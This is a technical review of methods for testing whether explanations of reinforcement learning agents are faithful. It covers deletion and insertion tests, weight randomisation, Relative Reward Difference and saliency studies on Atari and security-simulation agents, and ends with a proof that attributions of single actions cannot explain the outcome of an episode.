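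An explanation is useful if it helps people understand an agent or repair it. The SILVER paper tested usefulness by asking 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to infer which action a decision tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. The tree was a surrogate for the agent, so the test measured whether people could read the tree, and the accuracy score was still the only evidence that the tree matched the original agent. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) separates fidelity from usefulness more clearly. It compares its summary graphs with the agent's policy in one set of tests, and uses other experiments to find out whether people understand the graphs and whether the graphs help developers patch unsafe policies.

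### Deletion and insertion

The most common tests of attribution scores check whether altering the top-ranked features changes the output most, as it should if the scores are right. A deletion test replaces features with uninformative values, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly and gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues, for instance, restored 84 pixels of an Atari screen at a time and recorded the output for the action the agent had chosen on the full screen.

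Both tests measure fidelity to the action only if the recorded output reflects the choice between actions. For the miner with *a* = 3 and *h* = 2, with zeros as the replacement values, suppose the output is Q(override). Restoring *a* first gives 0, 6, 8 and restoring *h* first gives 0, 2, 8, so the ranking with *a* on top scores better. If the output is instead Q(override) − Q(wait), restoring *a* first gives −1, −1, 1 and restoring *h* first gives −1, 1, 1, so the ranking with *h* on top scores better. This is why Huber and colleagues report separate results for the Q-value and the advantage.

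The choice of replacement value matters as much as the choice of output. Huber and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues that found such tests unreliable and sensitive to details like the type of perturbation, and advised researchers to run several versions. Huber and colleagues followed this advice by replacing pixels with either black or random values. Saliency methods that used black themselves did best when the test also used black, and blurring did not remove the dependence. A high score may therefore mean only that the method and the test alter the input in the same way. Huber and colleagues left out deletion because it is too similar to how occlusion produces its scores.

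Replacing equal numbers of features may also remove unequal amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) criticizes tests on language models for this and proposes a correction for the expected information loss. For example, if most of a network defender's 52 input bits are already 0 and the test replaces bits with 0, most replacements change nothing. A ranking that puts all the active alerts first will then score better than one that correctly includes a decisive 0.

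Different explanations of the same decision can also get similarly good scores. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three gradient-based methods to neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Altering the location that a method ranked highest changed the network's decision in about half of all steps, and on average the three methods differed by no more than 0.02 on this measure. Yet they highlighted different kinds of input, so an analyst who relied on this test alone could have explained the same decision in three different ways.

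*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) observes that recent frameworks for evaluating explanations mainly suit feature attribution in static supervised learning, where there is no later step to consider. Cheng and colleagues report that researchers in reinforcement learning commonly remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance falls. They present this as a test of whether the explanation reflects the agent's policy or behaviour, but for features it measures fidelity to the outcome. An explanation that correctly identifies the road sign that caused the car's first turn would fail this test, because altering the sign does not lengthen the journey.

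In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) show how to run deletion and insertion over whole episodes. Their robot policy receives images from two cameras, readings of its own position and a written instruction. They divide a successful run into phases and treat each kind of input in each phase as one unit. They then replace the top-ranked units and rerun the task from the same starting state, so each altered action leads to new states and observations. They record whether the robot succeeds. The table gives averages over 30 simulated tasks. Higher is better in both columns because the deletion score measures the loss of success.

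| How the units were ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| By effect on task success (Kim and Park's method) | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| By loss of success when one unit is replaced | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| By immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| At random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Inputs that change the next action are therefore much more likely than random ones to matter for success, but this criterion is not the best way to find the inputs that matter. The comparison favours Kim and Park's method because the method computes its scores from the same kind of rerun, with the same replacement values, as the test. In the deletion test, the method had no clear advantage over replacing one unit at a time. The experiments also started only from successful runs, whereas a developer usually needs to explain failures.

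### Unreachable inputs

Atrey and colleagues' objection to blurring and masking also applies to almost every deletion or insertion test. The environment cannot produce a half-black screen or an alert with no machine attached, so a large change in output may reflect the strangeness of the input rather than the importance of the missing feature. If the test also alters inputs in the same way that occlusion or LIME did to compute its scores, it can share the method's error and appear to confirm those scores.

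Comparing several replacement values gives some idea of how much unfamiliar inputs affect the scores. Kim and Park tried average values, grey, blur and noise, and the resulting rankings correlated at between 0.73 and 0.82. They concede that the size of the scores depends on the replacement and may partly reflect the unfamiliar inputs. The agreement between rankings is reassuring, but it would also occur if the policy reacted badly to all four replacements.

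Beechey and colleagues consider how to represent a missing feature properly. A developer could train a new policy without the feature, but that policy solves a different problem and may behave quite differently. A special "unknown" value means nothing to an agent that never saw it in training. They choose instead to average the policy's behaviour over the states it visits that share the known features *C*:

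$$\mu(s_C,a)=\mathbb E\big[\pi(S,a)\,\big|\,S_C=s_C\big]$$

This uses only states that occur, so it avoids unreachable inputs. However, a feature the agent doesn't use can receive credit because it carries information about one the agent does use. In the earlier example, the miner's private chain is always one block longer than the public one, so *a* and *h* each reveal the other. Each therefore gets half the credit for the preference to override, even though that preference depends only on *h*. Sampling *a* and *h* independently would correctly give *a* no credit, but it would also produce combinations that never occur.

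The right choice depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know which input the network reads needs to break the correlation, even though this makes the states unrealistic. An operator who wants to know what information the decision reflects can keep the realistic states. Evaluators should specify which of these they want to know, since the same scores can pass one test and fail the other.

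### Randomising the network's parameters

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test, which they called a sanity check, that needs no altered inputs. The researcher computes a saliency map, replaces the learned weights of the output layer with random ones, and computes the map again. The researcher then randomizes the remaining layers one at a time, working back toward the input and recomputing the map after each step, until the whole network is random. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned and may only be tracing the edges in the image.

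Huber and colleagues applied this to agents in four games, using 1,000 states from each. They compared the maps by pixel rank order and two measures of image structure. They also compared each new map with an inverted version of the original, so that a change of sign alone would not count as a difference.

The test sets only a minimum requirement for fidelity to the action. A method could compute perfect scores and then assign each one to the wrong feature according to a fixed list. Its maps would depend on the weights exactly as much as the correct maps do, so it would pass even though every explanation was wrong. Huber and colleagues chose not to tune their methods on this test because it identifies methods that do not work at all but cannot rank the others.

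Poor results also need careful interpretation. LIME's scores looked suspiciously constant on one measure of image structure. Huber and colleagues think this is probably because LIME divides the screen into fixed patches, whose edges stay in place whatever the network has learned.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* combines randomisation with deletion, which makes the deletion scores easier to interpret. For one network design, altering the top-ranked location changed the decision in 47% of steps with trained weights and 27% with random weights. More than half of the apparent evidence for a faithful explanation therefore did not depend on anything the network had learned. For a second design, the figures were 49% and 12%, which is much stronger evidence.

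### Editing the environment's state

An analyst can also change the environment instead of editing the observation directly. In a network simulator, the analyst might remove an intruder from one machine and let the simulator generate the new observation. If an explanation attributes an action to that intruder, the policy should now behave differently.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) scores the fidelity of a written explanation. It derives predictions from the explanation, edits the state to test each one, runs the policy and counts how often the predicted action matches the real one. The benchmark contains 41 scenarios. Each explanation produces its own predictions, so some face easier tests than others, and an explanation that makes a few simple claims may score better than one that tries to cover the whole policy. Huber and colleagues note a related weakness in the work of Atrey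 and colleagues, who drew hypotheses from saliency maps and checked them by experiment. People had to inspect the maps by eye to form and verify the hypotheses.

Comparing the agent's next action with and without the edit measures fidelity to the action. Running the edited episode to its end is an unreliable measure of fidelity to the outcome, because the edit changes both the facts and what the agent sees. Removing an intruder will usually raise a defender's return even if the defender never notices the difference. To find out whether the *information* about the intruder mattered, the analyst has to alter the observation while leaving the intruder in place, which may again produce an unreachable input.

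Edited states may also be unreachable. In the chain-shaped network, a simulator might let the analyst give the attacker control of the seventh machine while the sixth remains secure, but no sequence of attacks leads to that state. Edits that follow the environment's rules often change several features at once, so a correct prediction confirms the explanation for those features as a group, not for each one.

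### Relative Reward Difference

Step-level explanations need a test of their own, since they rank time steps and not features. Yu and colleagues use the Relative Reward Difference (RRD). They replace the agent's action at the step ranked highest with a random action, let the policy continue, and record the new return R_select. They then do the same at randomly chosen steps to get R_random. With R_origin as the original return, the score is

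$$\mathrm{RRD}=\frac{|R_{\text{select}}-R_{\text{origin}}|}{|R_{\text{random}}-R_{\text{origin}}|}$$

In selfish mining and lateral movement, they replace one action. In driving and malware mutation, where a single step rarely matters, they replace a run of consecutive actions covering 5% of the episode. They average over 500 episodes and repeat the experiment ten times. The denominator adjusts for differences in reward scale between tasks. A score of 1 or less means the explanation did no better than picking steps at random.

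RRD measures fidelity to the outcome, and it does so in the real environment, so every state the agent encounters is reachable. That is a considerable advantage over deletion. A high score says nothing about why the policy took the action, however, and a few invented episodes show how much else it leaves open:

| Invented episode | R_origin | R_select | R_random | RRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The selected action helped | 800 | 500 | 700 | 3 |
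| The selected action did harm | 800 | 1,100 | 700 | 3 |
| Task that tolerates random actions | 800 | 700 | 790 | 10 |
| Task that random actions easily ruin | 800 | 300 | 400 | 1.25 |

The first two episodes get the same score because of the absolute value. Yu and colleagues chose it deliberately, since a critical step can bring a large reward or a large penalty. But a developer has to preserve an action that brings a large reward and replace one that brings a large penalty. Both cases appear in their selfish mining results. They took the five states that their method selected most often and had the miner choose a different action there at random. The average return rose in two of the states, by up to 0.271, and fell in three, by up to 0.443.

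A single method's scores can also match the size of features' effects better than their direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) intervened on 116 features inside a language model and compared the effects with the SHAP scores. In one set of tests, the scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.256) but almost not at all with their direction (−0.054), a failure that a measure of size alone would have missed.

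The formula does not specify whether to take absolute values before or after averaging across episodes, and the two orders can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation. If replacing the selected action lowers the return by 60 in one episode and raises it by 60 in another, averaging first gives a change of 0, while taking absolute values first gives 60.

Using a random action as the alternative is harder to defend. A car passing between two barriers will probably crash if it steers at random, so the step scores highly even if the policy was only driving straight ahead. A high score identifies a moment when random behaviour is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the policy made a significant decision. Showing that would require comparing the chosen action with another reasonable one, such as the policy's second choice.

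The last two rows of the table show how the score depends on the task. Replacing the selected action loses 100 points in the third episode and 500 in the fourth, yet the third has eight times the RRD because random actions elsewhere lose so few points. Scores from different tasks are therefore not comparable. If random steps have almost no effect, the denominator approaches zero and the score can become arbitrarily large.

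In fragile tasks the measure can stop working. When Yu and colleagues replaced up to six actions in selfish mining, or up to 30% of actions in driving, every method scored below 1. They suggest that long stretches of random actions end the episode early whether or not the stretch was critical. That would explain scores close to 1, but not scores below 1. Timing may be part of the reason, because a crash near the start loses more of the return than one near the end, so steps chosen at random could do more damage by coming earlier.

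Chance also distorts the score. When the policy or the environment is partly random, a rerun can end differently even if replacing the action had no effect. The KEEP defender in the fourth CAGE challenge would be especially prone to this, because its episodes differed mostly through its own random draws. If researchers take the absolute difference in each episode, this noise does not cancel out, so it inflates both the numerator and the denominator and pulls RRD towards 1, which can hide a good explanation. Kim and Park limit the problem in their robot experiments by giving the runs they compare the same random seed, and they keep the sign of each difference.

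## Whether attributions show what drives the agent's action

Most tests of whether attributions correctly show what drives an agent's actions use agents that play Atari games. The best-known criticism, by Atrey and colleagues, concerns the conclusions people draw from saliency maps. Huber and colleagues tested the maps themselves and got more favourable results. Both groups worked with screen images, so it is unclear how much of their work applies to an agent that reads alerts or call graphs.

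### Claims based on saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims, all based on the assumption that the bright areas of a map show what the agent was focusing on. Forty of the claims also included a proposed reason for the agent's behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental support.

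Many of the unsupported claims are stories about the agent. One paper reported that an agent in a racing game celebrates in advance, based on the bright area moving from the cars to the counter showing how many were left to overtake. Another concluded that an agent in an underwater game had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could refute a claim about "misunderstanding". A narrower version of the claim could be tested by swapping the diver for an enemy and checking whether the agent does the same thing.

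The supported claims show that a map can suggest what to look for in an agent's behaviour. One group suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, placed an extra pellet next to its usual path and saw that the agent did not eat it. The group also inverted a formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent repeated its old strategy and failed. Another group suspected that a submarine agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low, and found in test runs that it mostly died of suffocation. In all three cases, the evidence came from watching the agent play.

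### Changing pixels and changing the game

A saliency method that blurs or masks part of the screen changes the pixels but not the state of the game. Atrey and colleagues call this a *distortion*. It can show that certain pixels affect the network's output, but people explain agents in terms of tunnels and nearby enemies, which are not fixed sets of pixels. To test such an explanation, Atrey and colleagues change the state of the game and render the new screen from it.

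An intervention should leave the concept of interest intact. Moving a whole wall of bricks sideways, for example, is *semantics-preserving* because it keeps the tunnel in the wall. Teleporting the player is a *fat-hand* intervention because it changes the player's distance from everything else at once, so the researcher can no longer tell which difference mattered.

They also state every claim in the same form: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. This separates what the map shows from the two inferences the observer adds.

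They tested three such claims on agents for the games Breakout and Amidar. They trained the agents with A2C, an algorithm whose network outputs action logits and an estimate of the state's value. They changed the game state with ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets a researcher set every variable. For each altered state, they computed gradient maps, blur maps in the style of Greydanus and colleagues, and object maps, which are made by covering a whole object with the background colour.

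### Tunnels, scores and enemies

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the bricks at the top. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, and researchers have taken this as evidence that the agent aims at the tunnel. If it does, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be highlighted too. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, but the saliency pattern still did not follow the tunnel and depended heavily on the tunnel's location.

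This experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that had learned to use tunnels only on the right could produce the same result, and its saliency maps would then be correct. However, the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are does not hold.

Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent was using the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. All four changes affected the total reward, typically because the agent died early, yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were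 weak:

| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5–20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5–20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Frozen for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Countdown from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper says that only one of the correlations for object maps is statistically significant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values fit a calculation that counts each of the 1,000 steps as an independent observation. Successive steps of a game are closely related, so the true significance is lower. The correlations are also small, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for only 7.5% of the variance. Part of the correlation may come from the method, which set saliency to zero after the agent died, when its reward also stopped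 growing.

Changing the score changed how well the agent played. A player does not need to know the score to choose a move, so the agent must have been responding to the score's pixels, as the attribution maps indicated. But the brightness of the maps did not show how the score affected the agent, or how badly a wrong score would hurt its play. Some of the altered scores also could not occur in a real game, because a real score never counts down. The experiment therefore proves that the agent was sensitive to the score, but not that it relied on the score in normal play.

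The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they get closer, which would fit an agent that has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and then moved the enemies nearer and farther away. After these moves, distance and saliency were almost uncorrelated in the object maps, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039 for the five enemies.

The evidence from the blur maps is less clear. In recorded play, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one correlation was statistically significant. It was weak (−0.126) but in the expected direction, and it came from the enemy with the most data. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for these maps either, which is too strong a claim, but distance was probably not the main reason closer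 enemies were more salient. For the gradient maps, the correlations in recorded play were weaker, between −0.055 and −0.145. For the moved enemies, their table lists zero for the slope, the correlation and the p-value in every case, which looks more like missing data than a measurement.

### What these experiments refute

The experiments undermine particular interpretations of saliency maps in terms of human concepts, but they do not show that the highlighted pixels had no influence on the network. An object saliency map measures how much the output changes when the background colour replaces an object, so any object it highlights must influence the output under that replacement.

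Huber and colleagues add that when a hypothesis fails this kind of test, nobody can tell whether the map was faulty or the observer misread it. Atrey and colleagues draw a suitably limited conclusion, recommending saliency maps as an exploratory tool for generating hypotheses that experiments must then check. They also tested only three methods on two games, which is a narrow basis for judging attribution in general.

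Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier uses of saliency maps on these agents as mainly exploratory and proposes studying patterns of attention more systematically. This makes the analysis quantitative, but the measurements can be no more faithful than the saliency maps they are computed from.

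Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that the field lacks a complex system whose inner workings are fully known, so that explanations can be tested for truth and not just judged by how convincing they are. They point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, where they had planted the relevant feature themselves. Maier and colleagues built a differentiable copy of the Atari console that exactly reproduces the standard emulator's memory and screen in all 64 supported games. So far they have used it for a qualitative study of how the joystick affects the screen. Because the copy provides a known answer only for the console, and not for a neural network playing on it, a method that succeeds there could still fail on a policy.

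### A benchmark of five methods

Huber and colleagues tested whether the highlighted pixels affect the network's output, without relying on human concepts. They trained DQN agents on four games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, but played Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. They compared occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, LIME and RISE. RISE covers the screen with many random masks and gives each pixel the average output from the trials in which it was visible. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings on small sets of states and ran the final tests on 1,000 states from each game.

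Most methods did well when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Their maps depended on the learned weights about as much as the maps of the best gradient methods did in earlier studies of image classifiers. The main exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer. This is a serious failure because the output layer affects the decision most directly.

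To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Painting each region black instead of blurring it made hardly any difference. Scoring only the change in the analysed action's Q-value, instead of the combined change in all the Q-values, made the attributions depend much more on the learned weights. The fault was therefore in the scoring formula, which also inflated the private chain's score in the selfish mining example, and it was easy to repair.

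The insertion test gave more mixed results. The next table shows the average area under the curve when the test starts from a black screen. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row, because the Q-values are relative to the Q-value of the intact screen and the advantages are not. An action's advantage here is its Q-value minus the unweighted average Q-value of all actions.

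| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Best of three LIME versions | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
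| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The methods beat a random map in 38 of the 40 comparisons, often by a wide margin, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that attributions are unfaithful. But the best method depends on what is being explained. For the Frostbite agent, occlusion explains the Q-value much better than SARFA does, but the advantage much worse.

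Much of this success disappeared when the test used different replacement values. When the researchers started from random pixels instead of black ones, random maps scored higher than every method at explaining the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Huber and colleagues then switched occlusion from black to grey patches. For Pac-Man's Q-value, this raised occlusion's score in the random-pixel test from 0.54 to 2.98 but lowered its score in the black-screen test from 3.08 to 0.32, below that of a random map.

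Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods shows in general which part of the screen was most relevant to a decision, and that each measures something narrower. In Pac-Man the background is black, so painting an object black deletes it, and the resulting map shows which objects' presence mattered. Painting an object grey doesn't delete it, so that map can't be read the same way. They also found that some agents gave a fully covered screen a higher value than the real one, a sign that networks can respond strangely to screens that cannot occur in the game.

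The results vary widely between states. Occlusion's average of 3.08 for Pac-Man has a standard deviation of 3.2 across the 1,000 states. That many states is enough to establish that the method beats random maps on average, but a developer investigating one bad decision has only the map for that state, which could be much worse than average.

The experimental design also affected the scores. The researchers chose settings using the same measure they later used to test the methods, which favours the methods. But they used only settings that took about three seconds or less per map, which could lower scores. In the tuning runs, SARFA scored 7.03 with its best setting and 1.46 with the one they used.

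### From game images to security inputs

Huber and colleagues note that their findings about replacement values may not carry over in detail to agents that don't take images as input, because blurring and image patches have no counterpart there. They expect their other findings to hold for any agent that chooses from a list of actions. They didn't test this, but their argument is convincing for DQN agents such as those in selfish mining, lateral movement and malware mutation. A Q-value combines the value of the state with the value of the action whatever the input is, and the blur method's scoring formula has the same fault when its inputs are alerts. Agents with continuous controls, such as the driving agent, would need adapted methods.

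The criticism by Atrey and colleagues might seem to matter less in security, because the features have names. A high score for one of the bits that describe machine 7 in the second CAGE challenge clearly refers to that machine, whereas a bright patch in a game's saliency map could stand for a tunnel or for the right-hand side of the screen. Security simulators also store the state as machines and connections, so researchers can edit it directly without first building a tool like ToyBox.

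When input features have names, an attribution can show which concept is salient, but not what the agent has learned about it. Suppose that the attacker in a simulator always breaks into machine 7 at step 10 and reaches the main server five steps later. A defender could learn to use the alert on machine 7 as a timing signal for protecting the server. An attribution would correctly give the alert a high score, and an analyst would naturally interpret the defender's action as a response to the break-in. Someone would have to move the break-in to a different time or machine to discover the mistake. The score in Amidar posed much the same problem, since its salience was consistent with several explanations of how the agent used it.

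Security inputs also follow strict rules, so it is easier to accidentally create one that could never occur. The CAGE defender's 52 bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion combinations, but a simulator will produce only a tiny fraction of them. If two bits together encode three levels of severity, for example, flipping one may produce a fourth code that has no meaning. Blurring part of a screen image, by contrast, produces an input that at least resembles those the network has already received.

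Call graphs are harder still, because deleting a function to measure its importance leaves other functions calling something that doesn't exist, and the graph no longer describes a working program. The malware agent's four edits preserve the program's behaviour, so an analyst could compare the graphs before and after them. That would show how the policy responds to permitted edits, but it would not isolate the contribution of a function already in the original program.

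Functions in a call graph also matter in combination. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) criticises the methods of Greydanus and colleagues and Puri and colleagues because each alteration covers only local features and ignores their joint effect. Keeping only the high-scoring features may therefore fail to reproduce the agent's action. If a policy reacts to any route between two functions and two exist, occluding them one at a time gives both a score of zero, as it does with two alerts for the same intrusion.

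In security, the rules for valid inputs are usually written down, so an analyst can use them to reject invalid ones, while nobody has a simple test for whether an Atari screen could occur. The selfish miner's policy is also small enough to read from a table. Validity rules are therefore a serious obstacle for large graphs but a minor one for small inputs.

A defender that cannot see the attacker benefits from remembering earlier alerts, so some agents use recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. An attribution for the current input alone would miss an alert from ten steps ago, even if the agent was acting on its memory of that alert. Atrey and colleagues also warn that their approach would work poorly for repeated interventions on recurrent agents.

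### Explaining a defender of vehicle networks

Another design summarises the past in a few numbers and adds them to the input. *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (Shah, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that protects communication between vehicles and roadside units. The simulated attacker is in one of four hidden states: benign, probing, attacking or evading. The agent receives eight measurements of traffic and risk, along with its *belief*, a probability for each of the four states. A separate formula, borrowed from the mathematics of quantum theory, updates the belief after each observation. A PPO policy then chooses whether to monitor, raise an alert, throttle traffic or isolate the suspect. In simulation, damage was 22.2% lower with this agent than with a PPO agent that used an ordinary Bayesian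 belief.

Shah and colleagues applied SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM (a gradient method designed for image networks) to 80 test cases. They wanted to check that the agent's choices rest on real reasoning about threats rather than accidental links. In SHAP, the belief in probing made the largest positive contribution during reconnaissance, and the belief in an attack did so during an attack. The belief in evasion had a large negative contribution during deceptive phases, which they interpret as the agent holding back from escalating too early. The belief was also important in the LIME and Grad-CAM results.

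None of their experiments tested this interpretation by intervening on the belief. The closest experiment compared separately trained agents. Average damage was 52 without a belief, 36 with the Bayesian belief and 28 with the new one. The comparison is good evidence that a belief helps an agent defend the network, but it cannot show which inputs one trained policy used for a particular decision. In another experiment, the attacker changed its tactics every 50 steps, but the researchers measured only the resulting damage, not the attributions.

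The SHAP scores may also be computed from impossible inputs. The four probabilities in a belief must add up to 1, but Kernel SHAP normally fills in missing features from background data without enforcing this. For example, if the current belief is 0.10 benign, 0.70 probing, 0.10 attacking and 0.10 evading, and a background sample has 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, then keeping only the current probability of probing and taking the rest from the sample gives a total of 1.65. The policy was never trained on such beliefs, and Shah and colleagues mention no step to prevent them.

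The printed scores are also puzzling. The belief in evasion contributes −252,899 on the logit scale, where a difference of 20 between two logits makes one action about 485 million times as likely as the other. Unless the other logits move by similar amounts, contributions of this size would make the policy switch abruptly between actions. Yet Shah and colleagues take the smooth relationship between belief and SHAP score as evidence of a graded response.

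Even perfectly faithful scores would not establish that the agent reasons well. The paper's own figures for the damage and cost of each response make this clear. Added together, they give the immediate loss from one step:

| Attacker's state | Monitor | Alert | Throttle | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probing | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Attacking | 8.00 | 5.55 | 3.10 | 1.20 |
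| Evading | 5.00 | 4.05 | 2.60 | 1.70 |

Isolation carries the smallest immediate penalty of any response to an evading attacker, so an agent that holds back takes a larger penalty at that step. Holding back may still lead to a better outcome later, because strong pressure in this simulator makes an attacker more likely to start evading and to keep doing so, or it may equally be a fault in the policy. The SHAP score would be the same in both cases.

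LIME indicates that a belief in evasion makes the policy less likely to choose monitoring, the weakest response, which seems to favour escalation. This and the earlier finding could both be true if the belief makes the policy more likely to choose alerts or throttling, but only an experiment on the policy could confirm that.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses "do not prove causality" and claim only that the policy uses the belief and does not rely on traffic data alone. This claim is plausible and would be easy to test. At a recorded step, they could keep the eight measurements fixed, replace the belief with one from another episode, and see whether the action probabilities change as expected from the attribution scores. Each replacement would be a valid set of probabilities, although some might be inconsistent with the traffic measurements. Since the attacker's true state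 is available in the simulator, they could also check how often the belief was right when the policy acted on it.

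## Why explaining one action does not explain the outcome of an episode

Yu and colleagues' main objection to feature attribution would apply even to a perfect method. In their malware agent example, an attribution can identify the part of the call graph that prompted one edit, but it gives little insight into why the finished variant did or did not evade the detector. They treat this point as more or less obvious. It is correct, but writing it out as a proof shows how widely it applies.

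An attribution of the policy's output in a state depends only on the policy, the state and the method's settings, such as the baseline. The effect of a step on the return also depends on the environment's transitions and rewards. If both claims are true, the same attributions can occur with quite different effects on the return, so nobody can work out the effects from the attributions alone.

### One policy in two environments

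In a two-step episode, an agent starts in state s1 and chooses L or R. Either choice leads to state s2, where it chooses again and the episode ends. The policy picks L in both states. The only reward is 10 points, given for choosing L at s1 in environment A and for choosing L at s2 in environment B. The policy's return is 10 in both environments.

Replacing the policy's action at s1 with a random choice between L and R loses the 10 points half the time in A, an average loss of 5, and loses nothing in B. Doing the same at s2 loses nothing in A and an average of 5 points in B. Yet gradients, occlusion, LIME and any other method that examines only the policy give identical attributions in the two environments, because the network and its inputs are the same. Any formula that ranks the steps from these attributions will therefore give the same ranking for A and B, which must be wrong for at least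 one of them.

In a security setting, a simulated attacker might take over two machines in turn, one of which holds valuable data. If the simulator's designer moves the data to the other machine, and the attacker's observation does not include the data's location, the attributions stay the same but the step that decides the outcome changes.

It doesn't help to assume that the agent is well trained, since picking L twice is an optimal policy in both environments.

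The first premise needs a correction, because transitions can affect an attribution. SHAP fills in missing features from background data, and if that data comes from the agent's own episodes, the scores depend on which states the agent visits. Scores based on the averaging that Beechey and colleagues use for missing features also depend on the states visited. The proof still holds because A and B have the same transitions and differ only in their rewards.

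The proof also allows for a correlation in practice. In Kim and Park's robot experiments, inputs that mattered for the action often mattered for success too, but an analyst looking at a single episode cannot tell from the attributions whether that is true in that episode.

### Attributions of Q-values

The best reply is that many agents output more than a choice of action. A DQN outputs Q-values, which it learned from the rewards, and three of the four agents that Yu and colleagues explained are DQNs. The network itself would then differ between A and B. Without discounting, the exact Q-values for the policy are:

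| Environment | Q(L) at s1 | Q(R) at s1 | Q(L) at s2 | Q(R) at s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The Q-value of the chosen action at s1 is 10 in both environments, even though the choice mattered only in A. The gap between the two actions' Q-values shows this difference, because it is 10 in A and 0 in B. Integrated Gradients applied to this gap gives scores that add up to the gap at the current input minus the gap at the baseline. If the gap at the baseline is zero, these totals rank the two steps correctly.

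This is an exception to the claim that attributions provide no information about outcomes. However, the analyst could have read the gap directly from the network's outputs. Dividing the gap among the features shows which inputs it depends on but does not help rank the steps.

Q-values are also learned predictions, which may be wrong. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) explains an action by the chain of events the agent expected to follow, even if that expectation was wrong, and guarantees mathematically that the explanation is consistent with the agent's Q-values. In blackjack, the paper compares the final outcomes that two agents expect after taking another card, one well trained and the other trained on a small, fixed set of experience. A mistaken expectation can explain why an agent chose badly, but it doesn't reliably show what happened afterwards.

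### Shapley values for behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues take a different route. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), keeps the scores on features but changes the quantity that the scores divide up. Each version needs a rule for what happens in state *s* when only the features in a set *C* are known. The behaviour version uses the averaged policy from their treatment of missing features, which gives each action its average probability over the visited states that share the known features. The other two rules are:

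$$\text{Outcome:}\quad \tilde v_s^{\pi}(C)=\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[G_t\,\big|\,S_t=s\big]$$

$$\text{Prediction:}\quad \hat v_s^{\pi}(C)=\mathbb E\big[\hat v^{\pi}(S)\,\big|\,S_C=s_C\big]$$

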